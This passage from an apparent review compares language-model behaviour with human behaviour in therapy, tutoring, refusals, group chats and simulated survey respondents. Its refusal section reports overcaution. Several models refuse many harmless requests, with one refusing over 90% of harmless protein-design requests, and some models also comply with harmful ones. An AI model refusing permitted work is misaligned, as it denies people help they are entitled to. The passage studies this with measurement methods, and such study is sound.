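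The task may account for part of the low macro-F1 of 0.24. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 18% of the supporters' replies in the same human chats combined several strategies. Earlier tests often cut such a reply off partway and had the model supply the next piece. Bai and colleagues instead had models write the whole reply and name every strategy in it. In this setup, the language models often asked questions and made suggestions, which earlier studies had found such models rarely did.

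Six people with a background in psychology also rated replies to 25 conversations on a seven-point scale. An older kind of chatbot, trained to plan its strategies, reproduced the supporter's exact sequence of strategies 19% of the time and got the lowest average rating (3.80). DeepSeek-R1 reproduced it 4% of the time and got the highest (5.60). The human replies averaged 4.42.

This result doesn't show that choosing strategies as people do makes a reply worse. The planning chatbot may have written less well, and DeepSeek-R1 combined more strategies per reply, which made an exact match unlikely. The raters also said they favoured long, comprehensive replies, which might become tiresome over a whole conversation. Still, the result is a reason not to train a model only to copy the supporter's sequence of strategies, because matching the supporter's choices doesn't guarantee a good reply.

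### Counting behaviours by what came before

According to *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), most methods still give models little guidance on how their strategy should change from one turn to the next. One way to measure such changes is to group situations by the type of the preceding turn, then compare how often people and the model use each behaviour after each type. These *conditional frequencies* are more informative than the overall mix of behaviours and need less data than a separate distribution for each situation.

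Suppose that clients share distress in 40 turns out of 100 and describe events in the other 60. A therapist responds to the feelings in 30 of the 40 distressed turns and in 6 of the others, so 36 times in total. A model that ignores what the client said could also do so 36 times:

| After the client ... | Therapist responds to feelings | Model responds to feelings |
|---|---|---|
| shares distress (40 turns) | 75% | 36% |
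| describes events (60 turns) | 10% | 36% |
| All turns | 36% | 36% |

The total variation between the overall mixes is 0. Within the two types it is 0.39 and 0.26, a turn-weighted average of 0.31. The two sides choose differently in about 46% of turns. When both sides respond to the same turns, the overall figure can never exceed the weighted average, and the weighted average can never exceed the rate of disagreement, for the reason given earlier about pooling.

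Conditional frequencies still can't reveal errors that cancel out among turns of the same type. But they don't require paired labels, so they also work for live conversations, where the model and the therapist may face different situations. If the model's clients share distress in only 20 turns out of 100, a model that behaves exactly like the therapist will respond to feelings 23 times instead of the therapist's 36, but its conditional frequencies will still be 75% and 10%.

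*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with 13 therapist behaviours and six types of client turn. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models with human sessions of *motivational interviewing*, a style of therapy that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Experts had sorted these sessions into high and low quality, so the models were compared with good therapists as well as typical ones.

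GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 percentage points more often than the average therapist overall, and 18.1 points more often after a client had shared negative emotions. Advice at that moment is what the researchers most associate with poor therapy, and the overall figure couldn't have shown that GPT-4 overused it then. Since the gap at those moments was smaller than the overall gap, GPT-4 must have overused advice even more after some other types of turn, provided its clients behaved much like the therapists' clients.

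The conditional figures make the models' frequent praise look less indiscriminate. All four models remarked on clients' strengths more often than even the good therapists did. Three of them, including GPT-4, also did so more than the average therapist just after a client had talked about changing an unhealthy habit, which is when good therapists do it more than poor ones. But when clients defended an unhealthy habit, the same three models asked about their feelings 7 to 9 points less often than the average therapist, as poor therapists also tend to.

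The researchers set a strict significance threshold because 13 behaviours and six client types make 78 comparisons. The automatic labeller is a bigger worry, because its macro-F1 was only 0.58 for therapist behaviours and 0.77 for client turns. Its mistakes could easily produce differences of a few points, especially if it makes different errors on the models' polished prose than on transcribed speech.

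Chiu and colleagues also tried to correct the models with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to ask more about clients' experiences, its rate of such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, well above the average therapist's rate of about 44%. They measured only overall frequency, so the result doesn't show whether the new questions came at better moments.

### Predicting a tutor's next move

The preceding moves can also serve as a baseline. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, asked how well a model can predict a maths tutor's next move. In one of their two datasets, MathDial, tutors help simulated pupils, and each tutor message has one of four labels: probing the pupil's thinking, focusing their attention, telling them something, or a generic remark. The table gives F1 averaged over the labels, weighted by how common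 each one is.

| Predicting the next move in MathDial | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From the last two moves only | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from the conversation | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained, from the conversation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained, from the conversation and earlier moves | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A simple table of which move tends to follow each move predicted the tutors' next move better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had read the whole conversation but had not been trained on these tutors. The trained Llama model did better than the table only when it also received the labels of the earlier moves. Much of the predictability therefore comes from the tutors' habitual sequences of moves, and a model can score fairly well without understanding the pupil's mistake.

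Ikram and colleagues conclude that tutors' behaviour is highly unpredictable, but the difficulty comes partly from the labels. Even when the same Llama model could read the tutor's message and just had to name the move, its F1 was only 0.57. It often confused probing with focusing, which the human annotators had also found hard to distinguish. The study also doesn't report how often a second tutor would choose the same move. If they would do so only half the time, an F1 of 0.49 might be close to the best possible.

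On the other dataset, from a forum where tutors' messages can have any of 16 labels, the best F1 was 0.27. The trained Llama model mostly predicted the most common move, giving instructions, which raises the same concern as the model that always answers.

Two tutors may respond differently to the same mistake and both be teaching well. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) examined 2,444 replies to pupils' errors in 296 conversations. In each conversation, an expert, seven language models and sometimes a novice replied to the same pupil. Annotators judged whether each reply recognised the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. The larger models' total scores on these four criteria were close to the expert's on average, while the novices' were clearly lower.

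The models reached that level with a different mix of teaching moves from the expert's. They pressed pupils less to check their answers or explain their reasoning, and they wrote longer, more polite replies. Yet among replies to the same mistake, raters tended to give higher scores to those that pressed the pupil more and lower scores to those that were more polite. The models may therefore have scored well despite pressing less and being more polite, by being thorough in other ways. The ratings cover single replies, so they don't show whether a pupil who gets a full explanation every time learns to find the next mistake alone.

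## Findings on refusing, speaking up and stepping in

Reports often give a single rate for yes-or-no behaviours such as refusing a request. Suppose people would refuse 20 of 100 requests, and two models each refuse 20. Model D refuses 18 of the same requests as people, plus two others. Model E refuses only four of the same requests, plus 16 others. Despite their identical refusal rates, Model D agrees with people on 96 requests and Model E on 68. Chance agreement is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 for both, so kappa is about 0.88 for Model D and 0 for Model E, which does no better than a random baseline with the same refusal rate.

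The *hit rate*, or recall, is the share of requests people would refuse that the model also refuses. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses. Model D has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, while both rates are 20% for Model E. Models with very different hit and false-alarm rates can still have the same overall refusal rate.

### Ability and threshold

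*Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that each request gives the model some impression of harmfulness, and that the model refuses if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions for each kind of request form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

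d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. d′ is 1.28 + 1.96 = 3.24 for Model D and 0 for Model E.

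The table shows what happens, on average, if a developer moves Model D's threshold but leaves its d′ at 3.24.

| Threshold | Refused, of the 20 people would refuse | Refused, of the other 80 | Refusal rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.62 |
| Original | 18 | 2 | 20% | 0.88 |
| Low | 19.5 | 8 | 27.5% | 0.77 |

Two models can also have similar accuracy but opposite habits. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at a test of when a model should call a software tool. Averaged over the cases that needed the tool and those that didn't, gemma-2-9b was right 65% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Their accuracy doesn't show that gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

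The wording of a yes-or-no question can also affect a model's apparent threshold for acting. Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a room that was very dry or dangerously wet. Of the 21 models whose threshold they could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the situations warranted. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models, asking, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake. Four of these models mainly preferred the word "No", while the other twelve remained reluctant to act.

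Instructions seem to change a model's threshold for refusing much more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions a developer writes before a conversation starts. The average threshold (criterion) fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with explicit prompts that set a default for doubtful cases, while the average ability (d′) stayed at about 2.4. A model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe requests instead of 4.6%.

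The models differed far more in ability, with d′ ranging from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested these two and Gemini on only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them reliably. Replies that decline a dangerous request and offer a safe alternative were also labelled "not refusing", so some of the recorded misses may be good replies.

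### Refusing safe requests and answering harmful ones

*XSTest* (2023), the first test suite for needless refusals, uses safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (a process is a running program). It attributes needless refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended this approach to 80,000 prompts and added 600 toxic ones, so that a model could not score well by answering everything.

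The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which safe requests a test includes. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected safe prompts close to the boundary where models start refusing. On average, models refused these much more often than prompts from a general pool built by OR-Bench's method. Llama 2 models refused relatively few prompts from the general pool but far more of the borderline ones, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed less.

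Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models, many of them several years old, refused safe requests and gave unsafe replies to toxic ones. On OR-Bench prompts, Airavata 7B refused 41% of safe requests and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B made each mistake less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 7B almost never refused a safe request but gave unsafe replies to 30% of toxic ones.

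Across all 21 models, the rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03. If the models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refused more safe requests would answer fewer harmful ones, and the correlation would be clearly negative. Differences in ability raise the correlation, because less able models make more of both errors. The near-zero result therefore suggests that the models differ in both threshold and ability, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Harmful replies were also harder to label. Two automatic judges gave nearly the same rates of needless refusal (a correlation of 0.99 across models), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36.

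Tests of more recent models show how badly a refusal rate can rank them. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on *RefusalBench*, which has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin.

| | Refused overall | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Informedness |
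|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Informedness, which Weidener and colleagues call Youden's J, is the refusal rate for dual-use targets minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished between the two kinds of target. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished between them best.

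Weidener and colleagues describe the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 as a loss of calibration. Researchers with harmless projects were clearly worse off. But Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, so a lower threshold for refusing could only add false alarms, and informedness would fall even if the model could tell the requests apart as well as before. The change may also have been outside the model. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think fits a filter with a few standard replies. The figures therefore describe the service a customer gets, and not necessarily the model's own behaviour.

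The scores also depend on which requests a model is expected to refuse. The dual-use requests kept a legitimate research purpose, and the reference came from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins rather than from people's choices. When Weidener and colleagues used 15 openly harmful requests instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's informedness rose from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. *OR-Bench* acknowledges that refusal is "a false binary". Gemini gave partial, hedged answers to 64% of the dual-use requests, and these all counted as not refusing.

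### When to join a group discussion

An assistant in a group chat has to decide at every turn whether to say anything. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested this with artificial conversations containing deliberate gaps, such as a factual error that nobody corrects. Only about 13% of the decision points in the full dataset call for the assistant to speak. The published error rates for Qwen3-8B imply the following counts on 400 test points, 38 of which called for speaking:

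| Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding directly | 37 | 358 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning first | 16 | 84 | 0.11 |
| Trained to decide directly | 35 | 100 | 0.30 |

A model that never spoke would match the reference at 90.5% of these points. The best of the three versions matches it at only 74%, because it interrupts so often. It still finds 35 of the 38 opportunities, while a silent model would find none.

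Part of the difficulty is the threshold. Mendi and Bent retrained the reasoning version on a mixture in which half the examples called for speaking. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.36, but its *AUROC* went from 0.64 to 0.66. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random moment for speaking than to a random moment for silence, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. The model had learned to speak too often, with no sign that it had become worse at telling the moments apart. (The 95% interval for the second figure, 0.58 to 0.74, leaves room for a modest change.)

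The study also shows that label totals and agreement can diverge. Two people and GPT-5 each read 120 of the model's explanations and labelled the reason given for speaking, such as supplying data or correcting a fact. They did not judge whether the assistant should have spoken.

| Reason | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | 39 | 45 | 46 |
| Correcting a fact | 27 | 22 | 21 |
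| Defining a concept | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Summing up or reframing | 16 | 36 | 34 |
| Naming a source | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| None of these | 7 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5 used each label about as often as Annotator 2 did (total variation distance 0.03), but the two labelled 41 of the 120 explanations differently (kappa 0.53). The difference in their totals accounts for only four of those disagreements. The other 37 are allocation disagreement, meaning the two gave the same labels to different explanations.

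The two people agreed on 46 of the 120 explanations, with a kappa of 0.21. Their totals differ more, but the difference in totals accounts for only 26 of their 74 disagreements. GPT-5 agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other, as would a labeller that usually picks the most common human choice. Mendi and Bent conclude that the categories are too ambiguous for people to apply reliably, and that only comparisons between models labelled in the same way are meaningful.

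### When people take over from a robot

Robotics researchers often train robots with simulated supervisors because human supervisors are slow and expensive. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people step in. Eight people watched a simulated robot arm learn three tasks and took control whenever they thought it was failing or making too little progress.

They then compared three ways of predicting these takeovers on held-out data. One predicted takeovers at random, as often as people made them. Another predicted a takeover when the robot's current action was poor. Their own model predicted one when the robot had made too little progress over its recent steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that people took over at 8.4% of moments, the rate given to the random model.

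| Predicts a takeover | Precision | Recall | Correct overall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 85% | 0 |
| When the current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 | 66% | 0.06 |
| When progress has stalled | 0.175 | 0.606 | 73% | 0.16 |

The random model has the right total and a higher percentage correct than the other two models. A model that never predicted a takeover would score higher still, at about 92%. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore tuned their model to maximise F1, which doesn't count correct predictions of no takeover.

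The comparison of recall favours the stalled-progress model because it predicts takeovers at about 29% of moments, more than three times the human rate. A random model that predicted them that often would have a recall of 0.29. Its precision would still be 0.084, so the doubling of precision is better evidence that recent progress matters. About five in six of the takeovers the stalled-progress model predicted still didn't happen. Some predictions may have been only slightly early or late, which a moment-by-moment comparison counts as two mistakes.

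A model this imprecise can still be useful for its purpose. The researchers ranked six training methods by how well robots learned under real supervision, and the stalled-progress model reproduced that ranking exactly. This is encouraging, but a single ranking of six methods gives little evidence about whether the model would step in at the right moment for a particular user.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

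Kappa gives missed and needless refusals the same weight. Suppose people would refuse 20 of the requests in a test. One model refuses all 20 plus four others, and a second refuses only 16 of the 20 and nothing else. Each makes four mistakes, and their kappas are 0.88 and 0.86. If the four requests the second model failed to refuse were for help with a weapon, few people would consider the two models equally good.

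One remedy is to give each kind of mistake a cost. If a missed refusal is ten times as bad as a needless one, the four needless refusals cost 4 and the four missed ones cost 40. The costs also determine the best threshold. If p is the probability that a request is one to refuse, refusing is better when

p × (cost of a missed refusal) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless refusal)

If a missed refusal is penalised ten times as heavily as an unnecessary one, the model should refuse whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Model D's average penalty is then 13 with the low threshold in the earlier table, compared with 22 with the original, although the low threshold reduces kappa and moves the refusal rate away from the human one. Cohen's weighted kappa can take these unequal penalties into account and, unlike unweighted kappa, is higher for the low threshold (0.92) than for the original (0.88).

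Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest designing system prompts in this way, with a criterion that reflects how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. That ratio is hard to choose. Mendi and Bent trained the reasoning version of their model with a penalty for missed opportunities but none for needless interruptions. The reported rates imply that missed opportunities fell from 22 to 6 out of 38, while needless interruptions rose from 84 to 286 out of 362. These counts come from a single training run, and they make the change worthwhile only if a missed opportunity is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless interruption. That might be true of an assistant that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, but it is unlikely for one that defines terms in a meeting.

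## Findings from simulated users and survey respondents

Some researchers use language models to stand in for people, such as when trying out a survey before paying respondents or testing an assistant on simulated customers. For these uses, the overall mix of behaviours may be all that matters. A situation in these studies is usually one person facing one question, so item-level agreement depends on whether the model gives the same answer as that person.

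### How much human data can a digital twin replace?

Wang and colleagues studied digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. GPT-4.1-mini used a description of each person to predict their answers in 12 psychology experiments, each with two conditions. Shuffling the twins' answers among people in the same condition preserves both the distribution and the *treatment effect*, the difference between the two conditions' averages. It destroys the *paired signal*, the information about which people answered higher or lower than others.

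To measure this signal, the researchers subtract the condition's average from each human answer, do the same for the twins, and correlate what remains. Without the subtraction, reacting to the condition as people do on average would raise the twins' correlation.

The resulting correlation, ρ, determines how many human participants the twins can replace. A method called *prediction-powered inference* takes the twins' average answer in a large group and corrects it with a smaller group that has both human and twin answers:

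estimate = λ × (average twin answer, large group) + average of (human answer − λ × twin answer), small group

Here λ sets the weight of the twins' answers. The second term removes any constant bias, such as the twins' answers being too high on average. The precision depends on how much the differences in the second term vary between people. With the best λ, their variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human answers. If the large group is big enough to add no noticeable error, the study needs only 1 − ρ² times as many people for the same precision. Replacing a tenth of the participants requires a ρ of about 0.32, and replacing half requires about 0.71.

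The table gives four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | ρ | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

In the framing experiment, which tests whether the wording of the options changes people's choices, the twins came fairly close to the human effect but gave almost no information about individuals. In the proportion dominance experiment, the twins' effect had the wrong sign, yet this was where they could most reduce the amount of human data needed. The median ρ across all experiments was 0.028. The researchers also simulated each experiment 500 times with only 90% of its intended participants. At the original sample sizes, the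 twins never made up the shortfall.

A second test covered how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a topic on which personal information should help more. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same correlation (0.19), although their average errors on the group results were 44.8 and 15.8 points respectively. The researchers calculated the correlation within each party, so information about someone's party could not raise it by itself, which makes the test harder for the models than it sounds.

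Human answers helped correct the models' averages, but the models were less useful for reducing the number of human answers needed. With 500 human participants, the correction cut GPT-5.4's average error from 26.5 to 3.7 points. But when the researchers had to estimate λ from a limited human sample, estimates that combined human and model answers were often less precise than those from human answers alone.

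### Knowing the question or knowing the person

Digital twins can look accurate even when their paired signal is this weak. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared model predictions in four public datasets with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline uses no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

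The digital twins that Wang and colleagues tested came from one of these datasets. An earlier evaluation had compared the twins' accuracy with how well people reproduced their own answers when asked again. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of the human level, below the baseline's 92.6%.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the same question the model is tested on. A researcher who simulates a new survey has no such answers. A model that loses to the baseline can therefore still be useful for estimating averages, and in one dataset the model's average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. But high accuracy isn't evidence that a model's predictions are specific to the individual. The researchers reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's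 own answers over several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

To test whether model answers reflected differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the human and the model answers. The squared correlation between the remaining differences was only 1.8% to 10.8%, depending on the dataset.

Some of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict. People in the digital twin dataset answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in their differences from the average was stable between the two occasions. That 61% is an upper limit, based on people's own consistency, for predicting individuals, and the twins' 5.3% was less than a tenth of it.

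Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for only 6.4 of the 61 percentage points. A description of a person helps predict the rest only if it contains something relevant to the question. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions.

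Missing information may be only part of the problem. A simple statistical model that used the same personal records explained 15.4% of the variance, about three times as much as the twins. But this model had also learned from other people's answers to each question, so the comparison doesn't show how much more the twins could have inferred from the records alone.

Further training can bring the spread of a model's predictions closer to the human spread while making individual predictions worse. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the question-specific variation it recovered from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. The typical error in its averages also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the distribution improved in its spread but not in its averages.

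A realistic spread of answers can also reduce accuracy. If a model's answers have the same average and variance as people's and a correlation of r with them, its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the human variance. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error equal to the human variance, which is smaller when r is below 0.5. The highest correlation in the four datasets was about 0.33. Selecting simulators by individual accuracy will therefore tend to favour those whose answers vary too little, as with the majority chooser and the faithful simulator.

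### When accuracy and the overall mix move apart

Information about individuals can make a simulation more accurate for each person but less accurate for the group. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models progressively more of each person's profile. They measured the share of people whose answer the model predicted correctly and the total variation distance between the overall mixes of human and simulated answers. For three models on four topics, one measure improved while the other got worse in 18 of 69 steps (26%).

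When Qwen3-235B first received a fifth of each person's profile, its accuracy in predicting party preference more than doubled, but the total variation distance rose by 6%. The next table shows another case in which the model's accuracy improved while its distributional match worsened, for a question about whether immigration is good or bad.

| Answer | People | Model with 12.5% of the profile | Model with 25% of the profile |
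|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With the longer profile, the model predicted about 9% more people correctly, but the total variation distance rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The model had already answered "quite good" too often, and now it did so even more. Almost a third of people choose that answer, so predicting it more often can still increase the number of matches.

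The reverse happened when the same model simulated Chinese social media users' reactions to the collapse of a coffee chain's share price. With more information about each user, the distance fell from 0.16 to 0.12, but accuracy fell by about 5%.

Many of the 69 changes were small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so some of the reversals may be noise. The two measures moved in the same direction in most steps. The total variation distance also limits how high accuracy can be, so the two measures can diverge only so far.

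Simulating more people doesn't correct a biased mix, so even a poll of 10,000 simulated voters can produce a very stable but wrong estimate. The distance from the full human distribution levelled off at about 50 to 100 simulated people, while samples of real people kept getting closer to that distribution as they grew.

### Predicting a computer user's next action

Designers who test software with simulated users may care about each step a user takes as well as the overall mix of steps. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer user with separate components for functions such as perception, memory and choosing an action. They compared it with an ordinary computer-use agent and with the same agent told to act like a human user. All three used GPT-5.4. In a fixed-context test, each system tried to predict 1,208 recorded human actions from the screen and the preceding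 steps.

| | Exact action | Type of action | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 59.8% | 84.1% | 0.045 |
| Agent told to act like a user | 53.7% | 80.9% | 0.121 |
| Ordinary agent | 52.2% | 79.0% | 0.125 |

COGENT was better on every measure, so agreement and distributional match improved together. Its mix of actions was only a small distance from the human mix, but it got about 486 of the 1,208 actions wrong. The distance is calculated from eight broad types of action, such as clicking, scrolling and entering text, so clicking the wrong button instead of the right one doesn't change it. It is fairer to compare the distance with agreement on the type of action, which covers the 1,111 cases where the person's action belonged to one of those types. COGENT still got the type wrong in about 177 of these.

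The Jensen-Shannon distance also exaggerates COGENT's lead. COGENT's distance was nearly two-thirds smaller than the baselines', but it made only 17 to 24% fewer errors on the type of action. By Pinsker's inequality, a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.045 means that the total variation distance is at most about 0.05, so differences in the overall mix of actions can account for no more than about a third of COGENT's errors on the type of action. The rest must come from choosing actions at the wrong moments, or from predictions with no action type, such as a decision to stop.

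In another experiment, Chi and colleagues removed the part of COGENT that checks whether the previous action worked. Exact agreement fell from 57.3% to 53.6%, but the distance stayed at 0.056. Nearly half of the lost matches were moments when the person had stopped, which the distance excludes. Someone who looked only at the distance would have concluded that the check was unnecessary.

Exact agreement is a stricter standard than an assistant needs, since several actions may work equally well, but a simulated user should take the one a person would. Annotators listed the workable alternatives for 82 decisions. COGENT and the ordinary agent each chose a workable action 61% of the time. When they did, COGENT made the same choice as the person 32% of the time and the ordinary agent 18%, though the sample is too small to establish that difference.

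COGENT was less convincing when it carried out whole tasks. On 43 tasks from another dataset, it was still closer to people than the other agents were, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary agent and 0.42 for the one told to act like a user. But its action sequences were, on average, about twice as far from people's as people's were from one another's on the same task.

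COGENT also calls the language model several times for each action. On these 43 tasks, a baseline that took a majority vote over about as many calls produced action sequences about as close to people's as COGENT's were, although its overall mix of actions was less human-like than COGENT's. The test on recorded actions had no such baseline, so extra computation may explain part of COGENT's lead there.

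### Realistic groups of unrealistic individuals

A simulated group can resemble a real one even when its members do not resemble the people they represent. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for 43 hours and sorted what people did into six activities, such as using a computer or having a meal. They then simulated the five people who were there most and compared simulated and real behaviour on 13 distributions, including the time spent on each activity and which activity followed which.

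Pooling the five people before making the comparison made all 13 Jensen-Shannon divergences smaller than the averages for individuals. Pooling both sides in the same way can't increase the average divergence, so the size of the drop is more informative than its direction. The divergence fell by 0.020 for time spent on each activity and by 0.069 for the order of activities, so pooling hid more of the errors in order than in time spent.

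Some simulations chose activities using statistics from each person's real days. Their divergence for time use was 0.010, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 for simulations based on written descriptions, example days or just a name and pronouns. The match was close partly because the researchers took the statistics from the same days they used for the test.

Even with this advantage, the simulations that used statistics switched activity 32 to 38 more times a day than real people, who switched about 27 times. They also made each person's days too similar. The average divergence between two days of the same person was 0.097 for real days and 0.018 to 0.026 for simulated ones. This is probably because the statistics describe a person's average day, so simulations that follow them match the average but lose the differences between days. The study covered only five people in one office, so the exact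 figures may not apply elsewhere.

Cooperation in groups shows a similar pattern. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models. Players in a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. Two neighbours earned 7 units each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

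Llama 4 reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later levelling off. The researchers had picked it from nine models because its results were closest to the human averages, so part of this agreement comes from selection. Its simulated players were less realistic individually, and they varied less than people did. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

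The researchers also compared Llama with a rate-matched baseline, in which every player cooperates at random with the same probability, equal to the human average. On a less regular network, the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution of cooperation rates was 0.091 for Llama and 0.074 for the baseline. Llama's players cooperated in 31.4% of rounds and people in 40.5%, and this gap of 9.1 points accounts for Llama's entire distance. The researchers interpret the result as a lack of human-like variety in the model, but the narrow spread on the grid is better evidence for that.

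Llama and human players differed most clearly in how they reacted to their neighbours. On the grid, after a player had cooperated, Llama's probability of cooperating again was typically about 40 percentage points away from the human probability. After a player had defected, the model's response to having more cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random reduced the first error to about 26 points but didn't correct the second.

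Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that agreement on the group average may help forecast that average under similar conditions. It is not enough to predict how people would respond to a new incentive. If a policy persuaded some players to cooperate, the simulation could predict the opposite of how their neighbours would react.

### When matching the distribution is enough

Comparing distributions first is reasonable when the research question is about a group, as Ahn and colleagues accept. Many surveys also publish only group totals, so nobody can test individual predictions against them.

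Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBENCH*, took this approach with 20 datasets that range from moral dilemmas to economic choices. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. Models trained to follow instructions stated the percentages directly, so the test did not need any simulated individuals. The score compares a model with a forecast that gives every answer the same share:

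score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

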